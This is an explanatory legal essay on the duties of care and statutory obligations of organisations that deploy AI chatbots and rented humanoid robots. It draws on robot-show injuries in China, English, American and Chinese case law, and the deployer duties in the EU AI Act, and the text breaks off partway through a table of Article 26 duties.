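# Safety duties of organisations that deploy AI systems they did not build

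## What it means to deploy an AI system someone else built

An organisation deploys an AI system when it uses the system in its own professional activity and under its own authority. A hospital that runs patients' scans through a screening tool is deploying that tool, and so is a council that uses a chatbot to answer residents on its website. Many of these organisations bought, rented or subscribed to a system they did not build, sometimes from a company that had rented the most important part from somebody else. Here, "deployer" means an organisation that uses an AI system it did not build, and "developer" means the organisation that built the system or the model inside it.

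A model is a trained program, such as a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. A system is the whole product that a member of the public encounters. In a chatbot, that includes the model, the standing instructions that steer it, its links to company records and the chat window. In a humanoid robot, it includes the body, motors and sensors, the software that keeps the robot upright and usually a remote control. One company often makes the model and another makes the system, so the organisation that deploys the system may depend on several developers and have a contract with only one of them, or with none.

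### The chain from developer to public

Suppose a hotel puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about breakfast, the pool and late arrivals. A model developer trains a language model and rents out access to it. A software company that specialises in hotels builds the chatbot, which sends each guest's question to the rented model along with standing instructions and extracts from the hotel's documents. This company is the system builder, and it also counts as a developer. A reseller that already supplies the hotel's booking software offers the chatbot as an extra, and the hotel switches it on. A guest with a nut allergy then asks the chatbot whether the granola is safe.

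The model developer knows best how often its model invents an answer, and it can retrain the model, but it does not know that this hotel or this granola exists. The system builder decides which documents the model receives and what the chatbot does when they contain no answer. The reseller mostly controls the promises in the sales material. The hotel knows that the kitchen changed its granola supplier last week. It can correct the documents, send allergy questions to a human or take the chatbot down, but it cannot look inside the model and may not notice when the developer swaps in a new version. The guest knows about her allergy and sees a chat window with the hotel's name on it.

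A shopping centre might hire a humanoid robot for a weekend through a rental firm. The manufacturer knows the robot's weight and the force of its joints, and it supplied the software that keeps the robot balanced. *机器人双节“上岗”成流量担当* (母, 2026), a Beijing Daily report, describes a platform that offers several makers' robots for a few hundred to a few thousand yuan a day. It also quotes a manager at a rental company that reprograms the robots to play in a band, practise calligraphy or dance, as the client wishes. A rental firm that does this is a system builder as well as a supplier, and the manufacturer may never have seen the routine. The person with the remote control starts the movement and, if the routine allows it, stops it. The centre chooses where and when the robot performs, on what floor, and how close people may stand.

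Small accidents show how knowledge of a robot is divided between those who supply it and those who use it. When a Hangzhou restaurant rented a robot for its opening in December 2025, the robot lost its balance on the red carpet and fell onto a drinks machine. The owner of the rental firm told the national newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报, *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定*, 2026) that he had warned the host to provide level ground; the host blamed his staff's handling. The People's Daily article *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (人民日报, 2026) describes an earlier accident at a Shenzhen trade fair in 2016. An exhibitor's employee pressed "forward" instead of "back" and drove a robot into a glass panel, and the fragments cut a visitor's ankle. The manufacturer explained afterwards that the obstacle sensors switch off while the robot's face mask is open, as it was that day, a detail an exhibitor could easily miss.

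Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, write that no single actor has a complete picture, because developers know their models' limits but not how people will use them, while the deploying organisation knows the use but may not know the limits. They give three reasons why a risk can stay hidden from the deployer. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential for commercial reasons, it may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may lie in the combination of parts and appear only once the assembled system is in use. For example, an outdated allergen sheet and an instruction to "always give a helpful answer" could each look harmless when reviewed separately.

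Reed and colleagues use "deployer" to mean the company in the middle that adapts a model, which is the system builder in the hotel's chain. The EU's AI Act uses the word for the organisation that puts the system to use, which is roughly what it means here.

A deployer, unlike a reseller, decides which people will encounter the system and where. The user is the individual who types into the system or steers it, such as a guest on her phone or an employee with a remote control. A single booking can involve two deployers. Chinese rental firms, for example, supply robots either with an operator or "bare", meaning without one. A shopping centre that rents a bare robot and hands the remote to its own staff is the only deployer. If the rental firm sends an operator, the firm is using the robot in its own business while the centre uses the show to draw customers, and which of them has the robot under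 its "authority" is open to argument.

### Injuries at robot shows in China

On the morning of 12 November 2025, a kindergarten took its children to see a humanoid robot at the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. The fullest account of the visit is *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落 赔偿金额中未来美容修复成争议焦点* (2026), by the Yangtse Evening Post's news service, 紫牛新闻. The mother of a five-year-old girl, who had watched the museum's camera footage, said that the robot approached the children under a staff member's control, took two steps forward and kicked her daughter in the upper lip. The girl lost four teeth, two of them during later treatment. A museum manager said that the robot was still in rehearsal, not performing a scheduled show, and that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made an operating error. The family objected that there had been no barrier, warning line or guard, and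 that no one had given them the training records or operating logs they asked for.

The museum hosted the robot and seems to have owned it too, since the manager described it as a later purchase, unlike the rented machines in the museum's publicity. Unitree, one of China's best-known robot makers, made the robot, and the operator worked for Anda Chuangzhan, a Hefei company that ran the whole venue under contract. It is unclear whether anyone had reprogrammed the robot. When asked, an Anda employee would say only "we only provide operating services", according to the Guangzhou evening paper's report, 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026). The family settled in late August 2026 on undisclosed terms.

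In March 2026, four humanoid robots were performing on a stage in a shopping centre in Linyi, Shandong province. Staff had put up a safety line and repeatedly told people to keep back, but children climbed over it to touch the robots. During a martial-arts sequence, a robot's leg hit one of the boys. Liu Xiaocheng, whose rental firm supplied the show, told 法治日报 that once the robots had received their command, nobody could interrupt the routine in time. His firm paid the boy's medical and nutrition costs in full. The shopping centre hosted the show, and the robots' maker remains unnamed.

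The third injury happened on 1 June 2026 at an amusement park in the botanical garden of Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. A humanoid robot performing martial arts hit a boy in the abdomen with a spinning kick. Many children were watching from close up with no hard barrier in front of them, according to China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the robot as probably a Unitree G1, the cause of the kick as unknown and the park as the alleged deployer. It also cites the mother's statement that her son escaped serious harm. A G1 weighs about 70 pounds (32 kilograms), according to Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026). The robot's owner is not known. *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT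 en Español, reports the parents' complaint that staff had been steering the robot and offered no help afterwards.

In other cases, a robot in a Chengdu shopping centre left its planned path in February 2026 and knocked over an elderly spectator, and one in a Hunan shopping centre fell on a woman who was shielding her four-year-old. We can't calculate an injury rate from these cases, because press stories pick out the accidents with a video and there are many more shows. 母 reports that one rental platform alone counted nearly 200, with almost a thousand robots, in the first week of October 2026. The injuries are also weak evidence about machines that make their own decisions, since people in the trade regard the robots as human-controlled, and in Xiangyang and Linyi somebody had given the command. The cases do show each party's place in the chain when a stranger gets hurt.

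The trade behind these shows is growing very fast. The Yicai article *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026) cites figures from the market research firm iiMedia, which put China's robot rental market at about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and forecast more than 10 billion for 2026. By April 2026 a company register listed 153,000 firms connected with robot rental. The 2025 market averages only about 6,500 yuan per firm, the price of hiring one robot for a few days, so most of these firms can hardly have been living off rentals. Still, many suppliers are likely to be tiny and inexperienced, since, according to one amusement-park manager, anyone who can afford a robot can enter the business.

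Robot operators need no licence. A former rental worker told 胡 that operators do not have to pass an official test, as drone pilots do, and that a quick learner can handle the common models after an hour or two. In August 2026, an examination centre of the industry ministry and the robot maker Leju issued the first official skills certificate for humanoid-robot technicians, in three grades. The Workers' Daily piece by 柳 (2026), *三工视频·新360行之人形机器人训练师丨我是机器人的“班主任”*, presents the certificate as a yardstick for training and promotion and does not describe it as mandatory. The same month, a development zone in Beijing began to issue trial permits for commercial robot performances, with safety staff on site and electronic fences around the stage. The trial started with three companies, seven robots and fourteen safety officers, according to the Beijing News (新京报) report *首个具身机器人演出“试错空间”落地* (2026).

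### Three sources of duty

When someone does get hurt, or might, the law can reach the parties in this chain by three routes.

Negligence is a failure to take the care that the law requires. In outline, the injured person has to show that the other side owed her a duty of care, that its conduct fell short, and that the shortfall caused her injury. A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable harm to particular people. Any party in the chain can be negligent, because negligence depends on what that party did and what it could have foreseen. China's Civil Code imposes a closely related duty to keep people safe on those who run shopping centres, restaurants and similar places, and on those who organise public events. 人民日报 reports that a court in Chaozhou applied it after a delivery robot ran into a running child, not yet four, in a restaurant in 2024. The restaurant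 could not prove that it had protected its guests adequately, but the child's guardian had not watched him closely enough, so the court made the restaurant pay half the loss. Negligence may be harder to prove when AI causes the harm, because the harm must be foreseeable. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system can explain itself. A kick from a robot programmed to kick is foreseeable. Anyone who deploys a language model can also foresee that some of its sentences will be false, though perhaps not a particular false sentence about granola.

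Strict product liability depends on the condition of the product, regardless of how careful anyone was. The injured person must show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused damage. Under China's Civil Code, she may then claim from the producer or the seller, and in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court confirmed that the same holds for AI products. A deployer is usually neither, so these claims tend to go to companies further up the supply chain. A robot that performs its routine exactly as designed while a child stands too close may have no defect, unless the design is at fault or the manufacturer gave too little warning of the limits on its use. A defect can also be hard to prove, because the companies normally hold the logs that could distinguish a faulty sensor from a wrong command.

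The third route is statute, in which a legislature sets duties in advance for a particular kind of activity or machine. A statute can require a check, a record or a trained supervisor, and an organisation that skips it breaks the law even if nobody is harmed. A regulator usually enforces these duties, whereas the other two routes depend on a victim suing. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up certification both for self-driving vehicles and for the companies that operate them. The EU's AI Act places duties specifically on deployers, with its own definitions and limits of scope. China still has few statutory duties for performing robots. Fang Bin, a professor of AI in Beijing, told 母 in October 2026 that no rules yet deal specifically with safety and responsibility for such machines, which leaves them to the general law of fault and of defective products.

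### Why rides and public events are useful comparisons

Long before chatbots existed, courts and regulators had to deal with organisations that offered the public equipment built by others. A family that boards a roller coaster trusts a machine that the park bought from a manufacturer the family has never heard of. The family has neither the access nor the expertise to inspect the ride, and boards because the park is open and an attendant is letting people on. Similarly, the organiser of a public event hires the fireworks, inflatable castle or temporary stand from a specialist, and visitors come because the organiser invited them.

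People who encounter a rented robot or a hotel's chatbot are in the same position as visitors to a ride or event, and the host has the same reason for inviting them. The manager of one shopping street said that children run after the robot and their parents follow, visibly increasing the number of visitors. The Linyi routine also resembled a ride cycle because, once it started, the people beside it could not stop it in time. Rides and events have injured people for generations, so inspection rules and court decisions show what a host can reasonably do about a machine it did not design.

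Deploying an AI system is only partly like operating a carousel that someone else built. A carousel runs the same way every day, and anyone who alters it has to work on it in person. A chatbot can answer the same question differently twice in an hour, and its developer can replace the model remotely overnight. A chatbot also causes harm less directly, since a wrong answer about nuts in a dish hurts a guest only if the guest believes it and eats the dish.

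## When a host owes the public a duty of care for another party's product

Under English law, a person is not ordinarily liable for an injury caused by someone else's carelessness, even if they could have foreseen and prevented it. A shopping centre facing a claim over a hired robot, or a hotel facing one over a software company's chatbot, will want to rely on this rule. Whether they can depends on exceptions that courts have developed in cases about horses, doormen, swimming lessons and an inflatable artwork.

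### The rule in Glaister

The horse fair at Appleby, in the north of England, attracts about 45,000 people on its busiest day. In June 2004 a horse broke free from its tether there. When a visitor named Glaister tried to grab its lead, it kicked him in the head and left him with permanent disabilities. Nobody found the owner, so Glaister sued the town council for failing to arrange public liability insurance, rather than for the kick itself. He argued that this insurance, which pays for injuries to visitors, would have given him a defendant able to pay damages.

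The trial judge sided with him. The local-government lawyer Peter Wake explains that the judge relied on the fair's main site being on council land and on the council's leading part in a committee of public bodies that discussed safety before and after each fair. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in December 2009. The council had encouraged people to come, but it neither occupied the place where the accident happened nor directed what went on there. The WLR Daily report *Glaister and others v Appleby-in-Westmorland Town Council* (2009) gives a broad holding that the council had no duty to arrange the insurance or to see that anyone supervised the horses or kept them apart from the crowd.

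In *Furmedge & Ors v Chester-le-Street District Council*, the High Court (Foskett, 2011) quotes Lord Justice Toulson's general rule that "something more is required" for a duty of care than the ability to foresee and prevent another person's negligence. Toulson reasoned that negligence law rests on blame, and that if everyone who might have stopped an accident had to pay for it, the law would become a system for shifting losses. He also feared that volunteers would stop helping with community events.

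Toulson called this a starting point and described two kinds of relationship that can supply the "something more". The defendant may have a relationship with the victim, as an occupier has with a visitor or an employer with an employee, or with the wrongdoer, whom it employs or has in its charge. In an older case, for example, prison officers allegedly failed to supervise young offenders they had taken on an outing.

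### Control of the premises: the Dreamspace accident

In English law, an occupier is anyone with enough control over premises or a structure to owe its visitors reasonable care. An occupier need not own the place or control all of it, and several organisations can occupy it at once, each owing care according to its degree of control. According to Toulson, the duty also covers activities that the occupier allows others to carry out there.

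Foskett had to apply these ideas to Dreamspace V, an inflatable artwork that covered half a football pitch. Visitors walked through tunnels between its PVC cells. The artist, Maurice Agis, had toured earlier versions for ten years, but this version was new and he had no engineering training. In the summer of 2006 he took it to Liverpool and then to Chester-le-Street in County Durham, where the district council's arts officer had invited him after reading about the project. The event company in the case was Brouhaha International, a small Liverpool arts charity run by Agis's son Giles. It administered the tour's budget for a fee of £9,000 and supplied workers.

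On 23 July the floor of Dreamspace lifted, and Agis added some ropes and let people back in. That afternoon a gust got under the structure's rear edge and broke its ropes. Dreamspace rose, folded into a kind of sail and travelled about 85 metres before trees and a camera pole stopped it. Two women inside, Claire Furmedge and Elizabeth Collings, fell and died, and several other people were seriously injured. The wind was not exceptionally strong. An inspector from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that Agis had planned to use 40 ground anchors when even a simple calculation called for at least 80 of that type. On the day, the load on one quarter of the structure fell mainly on two anchors, where there should have been 20 or more.

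The council had been asking for a risk assessment since March. On 1 June Giles Agis faxed over a single page, which his father had written for an earlier version of the artwork. It listed 40 stakes, a team of stewards and evacuation as precautions against high winds, with a footnote that it was difficult to be precise about the maximum wind speed. The arts officer thought the page was not very comprehensive, and the park's operations manager thought it very basic. Both expected the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from the councils and emergency services, to pick up anything that was missing. But the panel could only advise, and the final decision lay with whoever was promoting the event. Nobody had properly explained this to the arts officer or the operations manager. The council's safety officer missed the panel's meeting, and only the fire officer asked questions, which were about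 escape routes.

By the 2011 trial the families had settled their claims, and only the insurers of the council and the event company were still arguing over who should pay how much. Agis had died uninsured, with no money in his estate.

The company relied on Glaister, arguing that it had merely lent Agis some labour and had no relationship with the visitors that could make it responsible for his mistakes. Foskett thought this somewhat circular, because if the company occupied the structure, it owed the visitors its own duty to see that the structure was safe, whether or not Agis was also negligent. He held that the company did occupy it, based on everything its employees had done taken together. They had glued the cells together, put the structure up in Liverpool, taken it down, put it up again in Chester-le-Street and then acted as stewards inside and outside it. Stewarding alone would not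 have been enough. He also took into account that the company ought to have realised how carelessness could injure people inside. Foskett added that the company would have owed a duty in ordinary negligence in any case.

The council owned the park, but Foskett was inclined to think that it did not occupy Dreamspace, since it had no physical control over the structure or the people going in. He did not have to decide, because the council had accepted liability for failing to carry out its own risk assessment. It had earlier pleaded guilty to a criminal offence for not scrutinising the artist's page properly, and the court had fined it £20,000. Its own staff could not have checked the anchors, but that did not excuse the council, which would have had to hire consultants.

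This concession makes the case weaker authority on landowners than it looks. Nobody disputed that the council owed a duty, so the judgment does not establish that everyone who hosts an attraction has to assess it. Still, Foskett described the council's admission as correct and wrote that any party promoting such a venture must take steps to keep the public safe.

Foskett divided liability under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which requires each party's share to be "just and equitable" in view of its responsibility for the damage. He started with equal shares because the council and the company had both made the mistake of accepting an inadequate assessment. He then considered what had happened in Liverpool, where Dreamspace was held down by water-filled tanks instead of stakes. It had occasionally lifted about 70 centimetres off the ground, and the company's site manager had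 closed it in windy weather, sometimes for a whole day. The manager went home to Greece before the move to Chester-le-Street. Giles Agis knew about the closures but told nobody at the council, and he accepted in court that he would have wanted to know if he had been in the council's place. Foskett found it hard to believe that a council with this information would not have insisted on considerably more anchors.

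The council wanted the company to pay two-thirds. Foskett thought that was too much because the council's own failure was so serious. He ordered the company to pay 55% and the council 45%, but conceded that there was probably no "right" answer. The artist would almost certainly have borne the largest share if he had been able to pay. The lawyers Grant and Caplan point out that the company had to pay more than the council even though it was a small charity.

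### Answering for a contractor

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer itself has done nothing wrong. This liability does not extend to independent contractors, who are hired to produce a result and control how the work is done. Most companies that supply chatbots or robots are independent contractors, since they run their own businesses and serve many clients.

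The pub chain JD Wetherspoon recently benefited from the distinction. In August 2018, two door supervisors employed by a security firm violently restrained a customer, Burger, outside one of its pubs and dislocated his hip. The security firm never defended the claim. A trial judge ordered the pub chain to pay £71,308.67, reasoning that the doormen were practically part of its staff because it tracked their hours, had a say in their uniform and could have them removed. Sweeting (2025), in *JD Wetherspoon Plc v Stephenus Bernadus Burger*, allowed the chain's appeal, reasoning that any business that hires a security firm will specify such things, and that the firm still trained, supervised and directed its own people. The head doorman decided where his staff stood and whom to turn away.

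Sweeting contrasted an earlier case, *Hawley v Luminar*, in which a nightclub was held liable for the actions of a doorman from an outside firm. The club's manager gave the doormen their orders, and the head doorman did almost nothing without her instructions. Courts have since put less weight on control and more on whether the contractor is really running its own business, but a host that takes over directing a contractor's workers still risks liability for what they do.

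The pub chain won only on liability for the doormen's wrong, and the appeal did not concern any carelessness of its own. Sweeting remarked that if the chain had set no standards for the service, it would have risked direct liability for failing to choose a competent contractor. Likewise, a deployer who points out that the supplier was an independent contractor answers only the claim that it must pay for the supplier's wrong. Vicarious liability also requires a human or corporate wrongdoer, and English law does not treat a robot as capable of negligence, although its operator can be negligent.

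A host is sometimes liable when its contractor is not. In November 2015, the day before a bonfire-night event on a common in Cambridge, a lorry delivering a dodgems ride ran over a woman who was pushing her bicycle across the grass. She lost her right leg. In *Jagger v Holland & Ors*, Tattersall (2020) held the driver 65% responsible and the event's organiser 35%, because the organiser had failed to keep pedestrians away from the lorries. The parties had agreed to deduct 12.5% for the woman's own carelessness, so the organiser owed about 31% of her full loss.

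The fairground operator owed her no duty of care. Under the hire agreement the organiser kept "control, possession and management" of the common, and Tattersall held that the operator's responsibility began only at the edge of the site marked for him on a plan. His workers had sometimes helped lorries across the last few metres, but occasional help did not create a duty. Clyde & Co, the law firm that defended him, advises companies sharing a site to put in writing who is responsible for which area. The advice fits this case, because the organiser and the operator had never clearly agreed who would look after the lorries on their way in.

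### Duties that stay with the host

An organisation with a non-delegable duty can hand the work to someone else, but not the legal responsibility for doing it carefully. If the contractor is negligent, the organisation is in breach, even if it chose the contractor carefully. This is a much heavier burden than an ordinary duty of care, and courts rarely impose it.

The leading case concerns a ten-year-old girl who suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson in Essex in July 2000. The swimming teacher and the lifeguard worked for an outside business. Two lower courts threw out her claim that the education authority had to answer for them, but the Supreme Court restored it. Sumption (2013), in *Woodland v Essex County Council*, set out five features that such cases share:

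1. The victim is a child or a patient, or is especially vulnerable or dependent for some other reason.
2. An existing relationship places her in the defendant's care or custody, so that the defendant has taken on a positive duty to protect her.
3. She has no say in whether the defendant does the job itself or hires someone.
4. The defendant has handed over part of the very task it took on for her, along with the control over her that the task involves.
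5. The contractor was negligent in that task and not in something incidental to it.

Few visitors to a robot show or a website would qualify, because they are not in anyone's custody. Sumption said that schools are not responsible for the theatres, zoos or museums they take pupils to, unless the school has also been negligent. On that reasoning, an English nursery that took its pupils to a museum like the one in Xiangyang would not have to pay for the robot operator's mistake.

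A hospital comes much closer, because its patients are in its care and reading their scans is part of treating them. If it sent the scans to an outside firm whose radiologist carelessly missed a tumour, it would probably be liable. If it bought a screening program that missed the tumour, a court would first have to decide whether the hospital had delegated part of its task to the developer or merely bought a tool. Sumption's five features do not settle that question, so any answer is an inference. Even if the court found delegation, the patient would still need to show that somebody at the developer had been negligent.

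English courts have also recognised non-delegable duties for exceptionally dangerous work. Sumption thought that many of these decisions rested on arbitrary distinctions and might need re-examination. A lawyer could argue that operating a robot that performs spinning kicks beside children is exceptionally dangerous work, but this would be a weak basis for a claim.

### The American and Chinese rules

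Section 415 of the Restatement of Torts fits fairgrounds almost exactly. The Restatement summarises American case law, and courts often follow it though it does not bind them. The section's original wording covers a business that holds land open to the public and lets a contractor or concessionaire carry on an activity there. The business is liable for bodily harm if it fails to take reasonable care to secure reasonably safe equipment and methods, even on a part of the land that it has leased out. The later Restatement (Second) keeps the rule under the same number. The landholder is liable for its own failure to supervise, so the rule differs from a non-delegable duty in Sumption's sense.

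The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania applied the original rule in *Engstrom v Huntley* (1942). A woman paid to ride a Tilt-a-Whirl in an amusement park and was injured because the young attendant was not paying attention. She could not show exactly what arrangement the park's owner had with the men who ran the ride. The court held that this did not matter, because the owner had advertised the park, invited the public and admitted operating it. The owner had to prove that it had taken proper care, and it had offered no evidence.

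By contrast, a Utah shop was not liable for an injury on a merry-go-round that it had let a circus set up in its car park. A four-year-old girl appeared to faint on the ride, and her mother fell while trying to climb aboard to help her. Tuckett (1969), writing for a unanimous court in *Pagan v. Thrift City, Incorporated*, reasoned that the shop had reserved no right to supervise the rides, and that nothing suggested they were hazardous or that the circus ran them carelessly. A jury had already cleared the circus. Because there was no negligence and no visible danger for the shop to discover, the case offers little guidance on whether a landholder is liable for letting an obviously unsafe ride run.

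Under China's Civil Code, when a third person injures someone at a venue or event, that person pays first. A venue manager or event organiser that failed in its own duty of care bears "supplementary liability", which means it pays what the wrongdoer cannot, up to a share that corresponds to its own failure. It may then try to recover the money from the wrongdoer. Suppose a robot injures a child in a shopping centre, the loss is 100,000 yuan, and a court sets the centre's share at 30%. If the robot's operator pays in full, the centre pays nothing. If the operator is bankrupt and can pay nothing, the centre pays 30,000 yuan, and the family may never recover the other 70,000.

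Luo Sikai, a lawyer in Fujian, applied these rules to the Xiangyang museum in an interview with Hu. He thought the company that employed the robot's operator would be directly liable. The museum, as the manager of a public place, would bear supplementary liability and could recover what it paid from the company. The robot's maker would owe nothing without evidence of a defect. His analysis assumes that the museum neglected its own duty, and no court tested it because the family settled. By contrast, the Chaozhou restaurant that had to pay half of a child's loss was using its own delivery robot, so there was no outside operator to pay first.

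The English approach is harsher on hosts when the party most at fault can't pay. Agis's estate had no money, so the council and the event company had to cover his share between them. Under the Chinese rule, a host with a modest share of the blame could have paid much less, leaving the victims with less compensation.

### The argument for a deployer's duty

No single one of these cases covers a deployer of AI, but together they support an argument with four premises:

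1. Invitation: the deployer offers the system to the public for purposes of its own, so the people who encounter it are the deployer's visitors or customers.
2. Control: the deployer decides enough about the encounter, such as its place and time, how close people may come, which questions go to a human and when to switch the system off, to make an injury less likely.
3. Foreseeability: a reasonable organisation in its position would expect that somebody might get hurt unless it took precautions.
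4. Reliance: the people exposed cannot check the system themselves and reasonably leave that to the deployer.

The deployer therefore owes these people reasonable care in choosing, setting up and supervising the system. The four premises do not show that it also guarantees the developer's care. That would require a non-delegable duty, and the premises do not include the custody that Sumption required for one.

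Foreseeability alone does not create a duty, as Toulson ruled. Nor does invitation, at least in England, where the Appleby council had encouraged tens of thousands of people to come and still owed Glaister no duty. A hotel with a rented chatbot differs from that council because it has control. The hotel picks the chatbot, writes or approves the documents behind it and can take it down the same day, whereas the council did not choose or tether the horses, and the committee it sat on had no power to direct the fair. Control also explains most of the other results: the event company put up Dreamspace, the Cambridge organiser kept control of the common, and the Utah shop had no say over the merry-go-round.

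A deployer may have little control over a model that only the developer can inspect or change, but it can still ask about safety and refuse to go ahead without an answer. In *Furmedge*, the event company's workers took their directions from the artist, and the council had nobody who could do the engineering. Yet both could have asked who had calculated the anchorage and refused to open until they were told. The power to refuse at the outset would be too broad a test on its own, because a landlord can also refuse to let a hall. The premise should therefore require some control over the encounter while it is going on, and a deployer with less of that control owes correspondingly less.

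Toulson's worry about volunteers is the other serious objection. A village museum that risks a lawsuit over a borrowed robot may decide not to show it. Wake notes that the Compensation Act 2006 now lets English courts consider whether liability would discourage desirable activities. That concern seems a better reason to demand less of a small museum than to release it from any duty, and it is a weak reason to excuse a shopping centre that hires a robot to bring in customers.

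This argument still rests on analogy. According to the case digest *Glaister and Others v Appelby-In-Westmorland Town Council*, Toulson accepted that a novel claim can succeed because "the categories of negligence are never closed". But English judges extend those categories in small steps from decided cases, and some of the analogies here are further from those cases than others.

### A robot in a shopping centre

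The hired robot is the easiest case. The centre occupies its concourse, the spectators are its visitors, and it has permitted the show. Toulson's account of an occupier's duty already covers activities of this kind, and section 415 would apply to the centre in the United States, as would the Civil Code in China. The product's use of AI hardly matters, because a programmed kick is foreseeable.

It is harder to say what the centre would be liable for. Suppose a rental firm sends an operator who makes the robot kick at the wrong moment. After the Wetherspoon decision, an English centre would probably not be liable for the operator's mistake itself, but it could still be liable for its own failure to put up a barrier. If its events manager had told the operator when to start every routine and where to stand, the victim's lawyer would cite *Hawley* against the centre. If the centre had rented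 the robot without an operator and given the remote control to one of its own staff, it would be vicariously liable for that person's carelessness in the ordinary way.

The Liverpool evidence suggests how a court might treat the rental firm. If the firm's robot has already fallen over or struck someone at one venue and the firm doesn't tell the next, it has withheld the kind of knowledge that added five percentage points to Brouhaha's share of liability. The centre owes its visitors some care, but the level required and any division of responsibility between centre and firm are inferences, because no court appears to have decided a case about a hired performing robot.

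### A hotel's chatbot

If the guest with the nut allergy eats the granola at breakfast, the hotel owes her care because it served her the food, whether or not a chatbot was involved. A clearer test is a guest who asks the chatbot whether it is safe to swim at a nearby public beach in the evening. It tells her that the beach is calm and has lifeguards until nine, but the lifeguards leave at six, and she gets into difficulty in a current.

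Occupiers' liability does not help the swimmer, because the hotel does not occupy the beach and a chat window is not premises. She would have to rely on ordinary negligence. The hotel invited guests to use the chatbot by putting it on its website to answer their questions. It also had some control, because it could have confined the chatbot to breakfast and parking. Whether the harm was foreseeable is as debatable as it was for the false sentence about granola. Reliance is the weakest part of her case, because a court might think that a sensible swimmer reads the sign on the beach, particularly if the chat window carried a warning.

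Her best argument may be that the Glaister rule does not apply. That rule protects a defendant from liability for a third person's acts, but the chatbot made the careless statement in the hotel's name, so the statement was arguably the hotel's own. A Canadian small-claims tribunal took roughly this view in 2024, when it held Air Canada liable for its website chatbot's wrong information about a discounted fare. However, that passenger lost only money, and such a tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. It would be an inference to extend the duty to physical injury, and a further one to extend it to a subject outside the hotel's own services.

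### A venue that only rents out floor space

Suppose an exhibition hall rents a stand to a robot company for three days. The company brings its own robots, staff and barriers, and one of the robots knocks a visitor over. The hall did not choose the robot, cannot control it remotely, and may not even know it is there.

Under English law, much depends on how much control the hall gave up. A landlord who hands over a space entirely normally stops being its occupier, but one who only permits others to use it, and keeps practical control, may remain one. A hall that can still enter the stand, direct the crowd and stop a demonstration looks like the Cambridge organiser, while one that has kept only the corridors looks more like the fairground operator, with a duty that ends at a boundary on the site plan. Foskett's doubts about whether the Chester-le-Street council occupied the artwork on its own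 land support this distinction, although that council had invited the artist, which a mere landlord has not.

American law could be stricter, because section 415 in its original form covers space leased to a concessionaire if the landholder opens the property to the public as part of its own business. The Chinese duty might also apply to the hall as the manager of business premises, though only for the hall's own failure. In all three countries, the hall's legal position would worsen once it learned of a specific danger. If its manager saw a robot move violently on Friday, the hall would find it hard to defend doing nothing on Saturday. How a court would treat a hall that knew of no danger is still a guess, and the four premises support a duty less strongly here than in the other two deployments.

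## What AI statutes require of deployers, and which deployers they leave out

AI statutes list specific acts that deployers must carry out, such as keeping a system's records for six months or telling job applicants that software helps to rank them, and a regulator enforces these duties. They are easier to predict than the level of care a court would expect. The manager of an exhibition hall, for example, cannot be sure how much care that is until somebody has been hurt and a judge has ruled.

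Complying with an AI statute does not prove that a deployer was careful. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, which contains most of the duties of deployers, leaves their other obligations under national law in place, so a hospital could comply with the Act and still lose a negligence claim. Deployers with almost no duties under an AI statute, including many hotels, museums and shopping centres, may still owe ordinary care to the people exposed to their systems.

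### Deployers and high-risk uses in the EU

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, defines a deployer as any person, company, public authority or other body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. There is no minimum size, so a family-run guesthouse qualifies. A "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The Act also applies to deployers outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU. For example, a London agency that screens applicants for a job in Dublin would probably have to comply.

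Most of a deployer's duties depend on whether the system is "high-risk", which it can be in two ways. One is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Only the uses named in each area count. Under essential services, these include deciding who receives public benefits, scoring people's credit, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding which emergency patients to treat first, but not answering the public's questions about any of these.

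An AI system also counts as high-risk under product safety law if it is a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. The Omnibus narrowed this category. As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, AI that serves only convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

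A provider can take a system off the Annex III list by documenting that it performs only a minor role, such as a narrow procedural task, and does not profile people. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), the European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly in draft guidelines from May 2026 and states that human involvement does not change a system's classification. A shop that uses software to rank job applicants would therefore still have its duties even if a manager makes the final choice.

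### The duties in Articles 26 and 27

The table below lists the duties in *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act help site. These duties apply only to high-risk systems.

| What the deployer must do | When the duty applies | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Use the system according to the provider's instructions | Always | 1 |
| Assign competent, trained people with the authority to oversee it | Always | 2 |
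| Make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative | If the deployer controls the input data | 4 |
| Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if it may present a risk | Always, with special rules for banks and police | 5 |
| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | If the deployer controls the logs, unless other law sets a different period | 6 |
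| Tell workers and their representatives before using the system on them | If the deployer is an employer using it at the workplace | 7 |
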